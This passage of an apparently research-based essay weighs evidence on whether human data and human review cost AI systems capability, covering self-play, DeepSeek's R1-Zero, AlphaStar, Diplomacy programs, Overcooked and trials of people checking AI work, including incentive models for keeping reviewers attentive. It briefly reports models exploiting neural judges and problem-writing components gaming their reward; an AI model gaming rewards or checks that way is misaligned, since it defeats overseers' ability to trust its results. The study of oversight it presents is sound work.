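The "examples only" model scores much lower than R1-Zero at mathematics, but it had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the next column is a fairer comparison. Calculated by subtraction, the penalty for starting from examples was 14.2 points on the Chinese olympiad, 5.1 on graduate-level science and 3.9 on AIME. Starting from examples raised scores by 13.5 points on one of the programming tests and 25.4 on following instructions, so the direction of the effect varies even among tasks that a program can score.

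The examples alone don't account for those differences, because the model in that column was also rewarded for keeping its reasoning in one language, measured as the share of words in the target language. Guo and colleagues tested this reward by itself and found that it slightly reduced performance. They kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. This small loss is a more direct measurement of a capability penalty from oversight than anything in the Go experiments, since reviewers have to be able to read a model's reasoning to follow it.

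### Later work on worked examples

Guo and colleagues suggest that human solutions can be poor teaching material because they often leave out the checking and rethinking that produced them. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that such solutions may be too terse or too unlike the model's own style, so the model copies their surface form without learning to find solutions itself. Small models are especially likely to struggle with an expert's format.

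Later experiments have found that imitating worked reasoning can either hurt or help. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a model for answering questions about videos scored 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4 on three tests after reinforcement learning alone, but 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5 when it first imitated worked reasoning. The researchers blamed low-quality examples. In *InftyThink+* (2026), reinforcement learning broke down without a short period of imitation. The model had to reason in a fixed series of rounds, a format it was unlikely to find by chance. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that when correct answers were scarce or unreliable, a small Llama model needed to learn from written-out reasoning, not just final answers.

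Worked examples of this kind often come from other AI models, so these experiments test the value of demonstrations more than the value of people. The results are consistent with the idea that an example helps when the model would otherwise almost never produce something worth rewarding, and hinders learning when the model can already do so. *RASFT* (2026) applied this idea in a training method that gives expert demonstrations more weight on problems the model usually fails and less on those it solves reliably. On mathematics and code, it did better than methods that weight all demonstrations equally.

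### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero still depended on a supply of questions with known answers. *LongZero* (2026) describes how researchers then tried to remove the need for either the questions or the answers. Some replaced the known answers with the model's most common answer, or with its own confidence. Others had the model invent the questions.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained language model writes short programs, turns them into puzzles and tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples of what it does. A computer runs the code to check that each puzzle is valid and to mark the solution. Because the model sets its own puzzles, it can in principle keep finding ones at the edge of its ability, just as AlphaGo Zero always played an opponent of its own strength.

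Such systems are less stable than the Go program. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a finding that training collapses unless the training data is filtered and the reward is tied to reality. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), researchers have traced the plateau in long runs to the part of the system that writes the problems, which learns to get its reward without writing useful ones. If the most common answer is treated as correct, a model can also get the full reward by consistently giving the same wrong answer.

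Some developers use human material to guide training. One system, SPICE, has a model write questions about documents from an outside collection. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes SPICE dependent on text written by people, and concludes that fully self-driven improvement in language models remains an open problem.

Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went furthest in removing human data. They started two models from random weights and trained neither on natural text or images. One model writes programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learns to predict the sequences those programs produce. As the researchers used more compute for self-play, the second model got steadily better at predicting several kinds of natural data, following a predictable curve. They call this a proof of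 concept. It shows that a model can learn some of what it would learn from human data without using any, but the improvement began from a very low starting point and doesn't show that the method can compete with ordinary training on text.

### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Training a reasoning model tests whether human examples are useful, but people still invented the training method. In *disco rl* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues automated part of that work by having a machine find the learning rule in reinforcement learning, which determines how an agent's network should change after each experience. Researchers normally write such rules as equations, after a long process of theory, intuition and trial and error. An established example, DQN, moves the agent's estimate of future reward towards the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next situation.

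Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network as the learning rule. It starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing from it. A large population of agents, each in its own game, learns under this rule. The system measures how well they do, calculates what small change to the rule would have improved their performance, makes that change, and repeats the process. The researchers then freeze the rule and use it to train new agents in other games.

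The researchers first searched for a learning rule using 57 Atari video games, and tested the result, Disco57, on two collections of games not used in the search. They then used all 103 games to find a second rule, Disco103. The discovered rules beat the best human-designed ones on some benchmarks and were competitive on others. They also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search, and improved when the search used more games and more varied ones. Keeping a human designer for this one component, the learning rule, therefore carried a capability penalty on at least some tests. The search for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 chip cores, whereas the human-designed rules had taken researchers years of work.

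The advantage may not hold everywhere. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested Disco103 on six tasks with small agents and a short training time, conditions far from those in which it was discovered. Disco103 beat DQN on two of the Atari games, Qbert (874 points to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389), and lost on the other four tasks. These results are only a rough guide because there were five agents per task, with large differences between them.

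Gaspard's main experiment also removed human-designed games from training. A new rule learned from 16 environments made of randomly generated neural networks. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, so a rule can learn something useful from artificial environments. But it did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks, and worse than Disco103 on five of them. Human-designed games may be better for training, or the rule may have had too little training. Its agents took about 225 million steps, while Disco57 needed roughly 34 billion to reach its best performance.

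Language models can also invent learning rules. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) had them repeatedly rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms and build on the better versions. The evolved versions had a median gain of 39.8% over the researchers' own implementation of SAC, a standard human-designed algorithm, across 17 simulated control tasks. The score rose from 302 to 647 on one running task but by less than 1% on a walking task. For several tasks, the results varied between runs by more than the average gain. The language models had also learned from human writing, including research on such algorithms, so the method still drew on human knowledge.

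### An automatic score and a human-designed loop

All the successful cases were tasks with a score that was easy to compute and hard to game. DeepSeek's team avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. They had no alternative for general helpfulness, so they used a neural judge for it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They regard tasks without a reliable score, such as writing, as an open problem for this kind of training.

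People also designed every loop. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method that works for unfinished positions, a network shaped to fit the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The program then trained for 40 days without intervention. Guo and colleagues argue that reasoning models need hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power more than large-scale human annotation. Oh and colleagues chose the games and designed the process that improved the learning rule. None of these experiments compared a run that people steered or reviewed with one that they left alone.

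Parts of AI research have a usable score, as the discovered learning rule shows, but each score can take a long time to obtain. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, or about 19 per second. If a laboratory judged each idea by a two-hour training run, the same number of runs in sequence would take more than 1,100 years. Running a thousand at a time would take about thirteen months and require a thousand times as many chips.

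## StarCraft, Diplomacy and cooperative games: where human data helped

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a random game of Go ends with a winner, which gives the program something to learn from. Random play teaches a program much less in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command hundreds of units while seeing only part of the map. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach the highest league in the full game, above 99.8% of ranked human players. It used human games throughout its training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, measured how much those games contributed.

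### Why random exploration failed in StarCraft

A StarCraft player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might work even better, but the program would have to construct the right buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft and fly them competently. Its first clumsy attempts would lose, so training would push it back towards ground units. It is very unlikely to get past this stage by chance. If a new strategy needed only 20 correct choices, and a random player had a one-in-ten chance of making each, that player would find the strategy about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

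DeepMind dealt with this by using human data in three ways. AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded games, so it could already build every type of unit when reinforcement learning began. The training method then penalised the network whenever its action probabilities drifted from those it had learned by imitation. In some games it also rewarded the network for following a strategy sampled from the human records, such as the order in which one player had produced the first 20 buildings and units. This kept the network practising strategies that it might otherwise have dropped after a few losses.

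An ablation shows what each use added:

| Use of human data | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and the strategy rewards | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418. Without human data, then, AlphaStar was weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. The penalty for using human data was 149 − 1,540, or −1,391 points, so the data helped enormously. (The scale differs a little from the usual Elo formula: a 200-point lead means winning about 69% of games.)

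Most of the gain over imitation came from using human data during reinforcement learning, rather than only as its starting point. Reinforcement learning that only started from the imitation agent gained 84 points over that agent. The drift penalty added another 380 points, and the strategy rewards added 140.

The ablation used a simplified setup with one map, one match-up between the game's three races, a less varied set of training opponents and a limit of ten billion steps. A longer run might have narrowed the gap. The test opponents had also learned from human games, which may have favoured the versions that had learned from them too, but this can't explain a rating below that of the beginners' opponent.

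Training on human data also did not limit AlphaStar to the level of the players it imitated. The version trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of human players, and reinforcement learning then made the program much stronger.

### Exploration without human games

*Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, still uses AlphaStar as its StarCraft example. In some other games where random play rarely earns a reward, researchers have found ways to train agents without human examples.

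In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program from random weights to play a simpler strategy game. Each player expands an army across a partly hidden grid, and the first to capture the other's base wins. A random player almost never does this on a full-sized map, so the researchers began training with the bases only 2 to 6 cells apart. They moved the bases further apart each time the program won at least 60% of its games against a random opponent. In the last stage, the bases were 17 to 28 cells apart.

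After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the program came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the game's public site. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the best earlier learning program, which had started by imitating expert players, and lost the other to a connection failure. The two programs also differed in their networks and training methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Generals.io is also far easier to explore than StarCraft, with at most 4,761 possible actions per turn and a simulator that runs over 40 million turns per second.

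The researchers replaced example games with a training schedule they designed themselves, so people still helped with exploration. OpenAI's Dota 2 program similarly used no human demonstrations but relied on detailed hand-written rewards. Straka and colleagues tested such rewards in Generals.io. Programs trained with them were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours but only 90 ahead after 48. As with human games in Go, the human contribution sped up early learning and then mattered less.

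The board game Diplomacy posed a harder exploration problem. Players command the armies and fleets of European powers and reveal their orders simultaneously. A turn often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games or hand-written rewards.

On each turn, DORA's network proposes a limited set of candidate actions for each player. The program looks for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. To find good actions that the network would not propose, the program takes a promising candidate, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps the new version if it works better. The network learns from the resulting equilibrium. Searching near good actions raised DORA's final rating from 927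 to 1,023, while trying random ones raised it only to 956.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA played 26 games against top human players. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck. Better exploration made human data unnecessary for superhuman play, at least in the two-player game.

### Seven players with different habits

The same method gave a very different result in the standard seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues used a version without conversation, so players could signal their intentions only through their moves. They tested one copy of a program against six copies of another. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

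| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

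DORA scored below average among the SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among the DORAs. Whether human data looks helpful or harmful therefore depends on who else is playing, and a single rating can't summarise either program's capability.

Seven-player Diplomacy requires temporary alliances, and there are many workable ways to form them. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but they have to agree on where to attack, whose unit moves and whose unit supports it. A support order is useless unless it exactly matches the move. Each arrangement can be stable once everyone expects it, but human players use only some of them, and DORA appears to have settled on others. Even two runs of the same training method produced programs that played badly with each other.

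This problem doesn't arise in the same way in a two-player contest. No opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average in a balanced game, however strange the opponent's habits are. But when several players need one another's help, an unexpected move by a potential ally can ruin a good plan.

### Keeping a program close to human play

In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the team tried to make a strong program that people could also cooperate with. The program, Diplodocus, starts with a model that imitates human players. When it plans, it assigns each player $i$ the utility

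$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy, $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's strategies, and $u_i$ is the expected reward. The strategy $\tau_i$ comes from the model of human play, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it. The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how heavily departures are penalized, so raising it makes the player act more like a person and give less weight to reward.

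If the expected rewards $Q(a)$ of the available actions stay fixed, the best compromise is to choose each action with a probability proportional to $\tau(a)e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that people choose that action and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for departing from human play. Suppose people choose a familiar order 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, but the unusual order scores 0.05 higher. The program picks the unusual order about 15% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$. A slightly worse human habit therefore persists only when the penalty is large.

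Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of $\lambda$ values, some of them high, and plays with a low value itself. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from the others and looks for the strongest response.

The team tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. Each program played only 50 games, so the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The evidence that the stronger version of Diplodocus was better than DORA is clearer, because the gap between their scores is nearly three times its standard error.

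Tests among programs suggest why starting from human data was not enough. Against a fixed mix of opponents, DORA scored 13%, and a version that started from human games but could drift freely scored 15%. A version that kept its original human-based proposals throughout the training games reached 20%, and the two versions of Diplodocus reached 28% and 29%. AlphaStar also gained a lot from its drift penalty, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out that earlier systems such as AlphaStar used such penalties mainly to help exploration and learn from less data, while Diplodocus used them to model and coordinate with people.

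Diplodocus found new ideas even though it stayed close to human play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related Meta program. Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, later retook territory there and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra began to copy its habit of pushing into easily defended areas instead of protecting home territory, and found that this worked well. He suspects that its full German opening would also improve his average result, but he avoids it because it commits him so heavily to one alliance.

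Human data is even more useful when players can talk. A program that developed its own language through self-play would almost certainly not end up with English. Meta's Cicero, which negotiates in English, needed extensive training on human demonstrations, according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025).

Newer programs can start with language models, which have already learned English from human text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* lets general language models play the full game with suitable instructions, while *DipLLM* (2025) trains one further to play the version without conversation. *DipLLM*'s experiments set one program against six copies of another, so they measure its strength against other programs but not how well it would cooperate with people.

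### Teamwork in a shared kitchen

Unlike Diplomacy, which mixes cooperation with competition, Overcooked is fully cooperative. Two cooks prepare and deliver as many soups as possible, and they receive the same reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the game to test whether programs that had learned only with other programs could work with a person.

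They illustrate the difference with a small example. In a competition, a program plans for its opponent's best reply, which would earn the program 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program earns 7 instead. In a cooperative game, a program chooses a plan worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but both earn only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Wrongly assuming that the other player is perfect therefore does no harm in the competition but loses most of the expected points in the cooperative game.

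Programs trained by self-play scored very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of human play. One learned to use only the upper of two cooking pots, and stood waiting for its human partner to deliver soup from that pot while the partner filled the other one. In a circular kitchen, programs would move in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

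In a test with 60 people, a program trained alongside a model of human players did better than the self-play programs in three of the five kitchens, and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around their partners' habits.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, that training with an erratic human model might simply expose a program to more situations, whether or not the model resembled people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues later achieved better teamwork without human data, in a way that supports this explanation (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021). They trained 32 programs separately and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training, then trained a new program to work with all 96 of these partners. The separately trained partners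 had different habits, and the early versions stood in for unskilled players.

In a study with 114 people, this program delivered more soups than either a self-play program or one trained with a model of human players. Participants also preferred it as a partner. When the researchers left out the unskilled partners and trained it only with fully trained ones, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. But the method requires a reward that matches what people want from the task, and a more complex game might need an unrealistic number of training partners.

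*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that programs that seemed to have incompatible habits often just lacked experience. In one kitchen, pairs of programs that had trained together scored 163, but pairs from separate training runs scored only 59. The researchers then started training games from situations that had occurred when programs from separate runs played together, while still training each program only with itself. The scores rose to 184 and 140, which cut the gap by more than half, from 104 points to 44. This was not enough in new kitchens where players had to share hidden information, such as which recipe to cook. None of the tests included people.

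A team of a person and a program may score lower than a team of two programs, even when the program works well with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested another method based on varied partners with 40 people. The resulting program coordinated well with them, but teams with a person still generally scored lower than teams of programs, which the researchers attribute to the participants' differing experience with the game. This is a capability penalty for giving a person half of the cooking. It doesn't show whether human reviewers, who would do none of the cooking, might improve the result.

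### Exploration and compatibility in AI research

Human data helped in two ways in these games. It made exploration easier by giving programs examples of useful behaviour that they would rarely find by chance, and it made them compatible with people. Exploration affects how strong a program can become even if it never plays with people, but more computing, an easier training schedule or a better search can replace the human examples. Compatibility matters when success depends on how others respond. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play alone can't guarantee compatibility, even with unlimited computing, because a program can't learn from the game alone which of many workable conventions people use.

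AI research probably needs help with exploration, because a random series of code changes would almost never produce a useful result. The substitutes for human data that worked in Generals.io and Diplomacy depended on a fast simulator and a clear winner, and most research has neither. But current agents, like R1-Zero, already get much of the needed help from human text. That is a reason to keep using human data, but it doesn't show that a person should approve each experiment.

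How much compatibility matters depends on how the result is used. The result of a checkable task, such as a faster sorting algorithm, can be useful even if nobody understands how it works, but an explanation of why a model fails on long documents is useful to a research team only if someone can follow it and act on it. If people must choose the next experiment or decide whether to release a model, a system that produces better findings in a form they can't use may slow the whole pipeline.

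People can also adapt to AI systems. Dharna and colleagues describe how professional Go players took up patterns that AlphaGo Zero had discovered, as Zijlstra did with patterns from Diplodocus. This lets people benefit from ideas that were not in the human data, but they need time to study them. In a research pipeline, that time would be one of the drawbacks of keeping people involved.

Research agents would still need shared conventions if no people were involved, because they also have to use one another's work. The two DORA programs had the same design and still cooperated badly. Human language and research practice give separately trained agents a common way to exchange results. Agents that train only with one another might develop more efficient conventions, but a human reviewer who joined them later could be in the same position as SearchBot among six DORAs. An experiment would then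 show a large penalty for including the reviewer, even if the penalty came from the agents' training and not from any lack of skill in the reviewer.

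## Experiments on people working with AI

When professionals used a language model for written work, better models did not lead to better results. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Experts graded the work from 0 to 7. People working alone scored 3.52 on average, and the best models working alone scored above 6. People using a model scored about 4.35, whichever model they had. The participants therefore improved the output of weak models and worsened that of strong ones.

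Merali assigned each participant at random to one of 13 models or to a control group without AI. The tasks came from the participants' own professions, such as evaluating a vendor's contract or interpreting a statistical test. Graders with more than five years' experience in the field also marked answers the models wrote by themselves. These quality comparisons cover only the tasks that needed no tools beyond a chat window.

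| Model | Grade of the model alone | Grade of a person using it | Penalty for involving the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.35 | −1.05 to −0.65 |
| Strongest | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.35 | +0.65 to +1.65 |

The models' own grades rose by about 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. At that rate, a model that scores 3.5 needs about 46 times as much compute to reach 4.35, the point beyond which a person's involvement lowers the grade. Training compute in the sample grew about sixfold a year, so a 46-fold increase would take a little over two years.

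Participants did benefit from the better models, since each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali suggests that people stopped once their work met a fixed standard, but this can't be the whole explanation. A grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay from $15 to $30, so handing in a strong model's answer unchanged would often have earned the bonus within minutes. Perhaps many participants couldn't tell that the answer was good enough. They may also have asked the model for only part of the task and never seen its best answer. The trial doesn't separate these causes.

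It also tested fairly short tasks, of 20 to 60 minutes, and the models had none of the tools agents use. The participants knew their own fields but were not specialists in reviewing. They wrote the final answer themselves, so they could spoil a good draft by rewriting it. A reviewer who can only accept or reject a draft can't do that, but can still reject good work.

### Pooled results from other experiments

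Merali's result fits a pattern in earlier experiments, most of which used simpler AI systems. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 lower on a standardised scale than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

The average combined gains and losses. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the pair tended to beat both. When the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI, which is a capability penalty. Pairs also showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Approving or rejecting an experiment is a decision, while designing one is closer to creation, so the same researcher might hurt results when reviewing experiments and improve them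 when designing experiments. However, Merali's tasks were also mostly creative, and people still lowered the quality of the strongest models' work, so whether the human or the AI is stronger seems to matter more than the type of task.

An average score can also fail to reflect the main reason for keeping a reviewer. One of the paper's referees, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected that people supervise accurate systems mainly to prevent rare, serious errors. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. Suppose an AI gets 990 of 1,000 decisions right, and two of its ten mistakes would each ruin a month's work. A reviewer catches those two but wrongly reverses 15 good decisions. Most companies would gladly keep this reviewer, but accuracy falls from 99% to 97.7%, so an experiment would show a penalty of 1.3 points.

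The same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI found a larger average shortfall, of 0.35. But *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, presents a reanalysis that suggests the earlier conclusion was too pessimistic because it underestimated how much people learn. If so, an experiment that gives people half an hour with an unfamiliar system will overstate the penalty for a reviewer who has worked with it for months and seen which of its results held up.

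MIT researchers found that a capable assistant can also make a team less accurate if people don't realise it is telling them something they already know, according to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. For example, if a researcher's belief and a model's answer both come from the same flawed paper, their agreement adds no evidence. A researcher who treats the model's answer as a second opinion will become too confident.

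### What trials with software developers measure

The best-known experiment on AI and programming also found that a combination did worse than one side alone, but that side was people, so the result doesn't show a penalty for human involvement. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

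In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to the setting and don't conclude that AI is useless elsewhere. If developers can misjudge the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, a company can't rely on its researchers' impressions of whether review slows them down.

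The 19% slowdown is not a measure of the capability penalty, because the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone. A task that took a developer two hours without AI would take about 2.4 hours with it. If an agent could have finished the task alone in one hour, keeping the developer would have imposed a time penalty of 140%. But if no agent of early 2025 could have produced code that the project would accept, removing the developer would have stopped the work. The trial's result is consistent with both possibilities. Another developer also typically reviewed the finished code, whether or not its author had used AI, so the trial didn't measure the effect of removing review.

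METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In the raw results, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The developers who avoid working without AI, and the tasks they hold back, are probably the ones that gain the most from it, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger.

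Even a larger speed-up wouldn't measure the penalty. Researchers call such experiments human uplift studies because they measure how much AI improves human performance. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run them. Of the 16 studies discussed, 15 were randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a language model. This design is sensible for estimating how much a new model will help its users, or would-be attackers, but it lacks the AI-only group that Chan and colleagues propose.

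### Why reviewers miss errors

*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a recent test in which researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to check an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. Some people worked alone, and others had one of two AI assistants. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, people without help caught the mistake 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people with help. The people with help made up for this by doing better when the AI was right. A group without people would have been particularly informative in this test.

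An approval gate exists to catch errors, so greater accuracy elsewhere doesn't make up for missing more of them. If a company gave its reviewers an assistant and checked only their average accuracy, it would see no harm, even though the reviewers were missing many more mistakes.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. Some participants had about ten minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading comprehension before losing access to it. They then did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had help. It is unclear whether the effect lasts or would be the same for specialists.

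Even a skilled reviewer may have little reason to check an AI's work carefully. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon developed an economic model of this problem, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. As an AI becomes more reliable, a reviewer has to read more correct work to find each error, so paying someone to stay alert becomes more expensive. An organisation might then rationally drop the reviewer and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

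Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version of the model. In a simple case, an AI makes an error with probability $p$, and a worker who puts in effort $e$, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability $e$. The employer can't see the effort, which costs the worker $e^2/2$ dollars per task, and pays $R$ dollars for each correct result. The worker's expected gain is

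$$R\,\bigl(1 - p(1-e)\bigr) - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

This is largest when $e = Rp$. Effort affects the worker's pay only when the AI is wrong, so the incentive shrinks along with the error rate. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to pay $5 per correct result if the AI errs 10% of the time, $50 if it errs 1%, and $500 if it errs 0.1%. The effort costs the worker less than 13 cents in each case.

More elaborate payment schemes, including random spot checks, don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on how accurate the results are, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

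Their solution is for the employer to plant errors, making the AI give a wrong answer in a known share $\rho$ of tasks, and to pay a bonus $b$ whenever the worker corrects one. In the simple case, the worker's optimal effort is then $e = \rho b$, regardless of the AI's own error rate. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of $10, the effort is 0.5 and the bonuses average 25 cents per task.

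In AI research, someone would have to prepare experiments with realistic flaws, such as a model trained on text that included the test questions, and keep them out of the real results. If 5% of the material contained planted errors, reviewing it would also take about 5% of the reviewers' time. That small addition to the penalty would be worthwhile if it kept reviewers attentive, and the planted errors would show how many errors they catch.

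The workers in these models care only about money and effort, but many researchers also care whether their results are true. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone can't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. It recommends AI systems that are reliable at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to check for errors.

### Referring only some cases to people

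A system can apply the same idea case by case if it can reliably estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with online participants who judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

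In a first experiment, 1,501 people saw the AI's probabilities and made the final decision. When the AI was completely unsure, at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, much better than chance. When the AI put the probability at about 81%, they were right 79% of the time, slightly less than the 81% they would have achieved by following the AI.

The best policy therefore depends on the case. If $x$ is the AI's probability that a statement is true and $V(x)$ is the share of such cases that people judge correctly, the system should decide by itself whenever

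$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x)$$

Here this meant letting the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and referring the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested several such policies in a second experiment:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People in every case, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI in every case | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |
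| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.7% |

Having people decide every case produced a penalty of 1 percentage point, although there was no such penalty in the first experiment. With the same people and the same AI, referring only the uncertain cases to people produced a gain of 1.6 points. This also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. In the cases the AI referred to people, showing them its probability made almost no difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the work well.

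People did badly in the other cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, as the incentive model would predict. But spending less time had only a small effect on how accurate their own information was. Some of the reduction was probably sensible, since there is less to find when the AI is certain.

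Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 that could search the web. They assumed that people would respond to any given probability as they had in the experiment, which the researchers didn't repeat.

| Model | AI decides every case | People decide every case, seeing the AI's probability | AI refers uncertain cases | Share of cases referred |
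|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the better model, the penalty for having people decide every case is 3.4 points, while the gain from referring uncertain cases to them almost disappears. The trend matches Merali's, but the participants in this experiment were amateurs doing a task that took less than a minute. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's disagreements with the answer key and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so even the small remaining gain is uncertain.

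### What might hold for expert researchers

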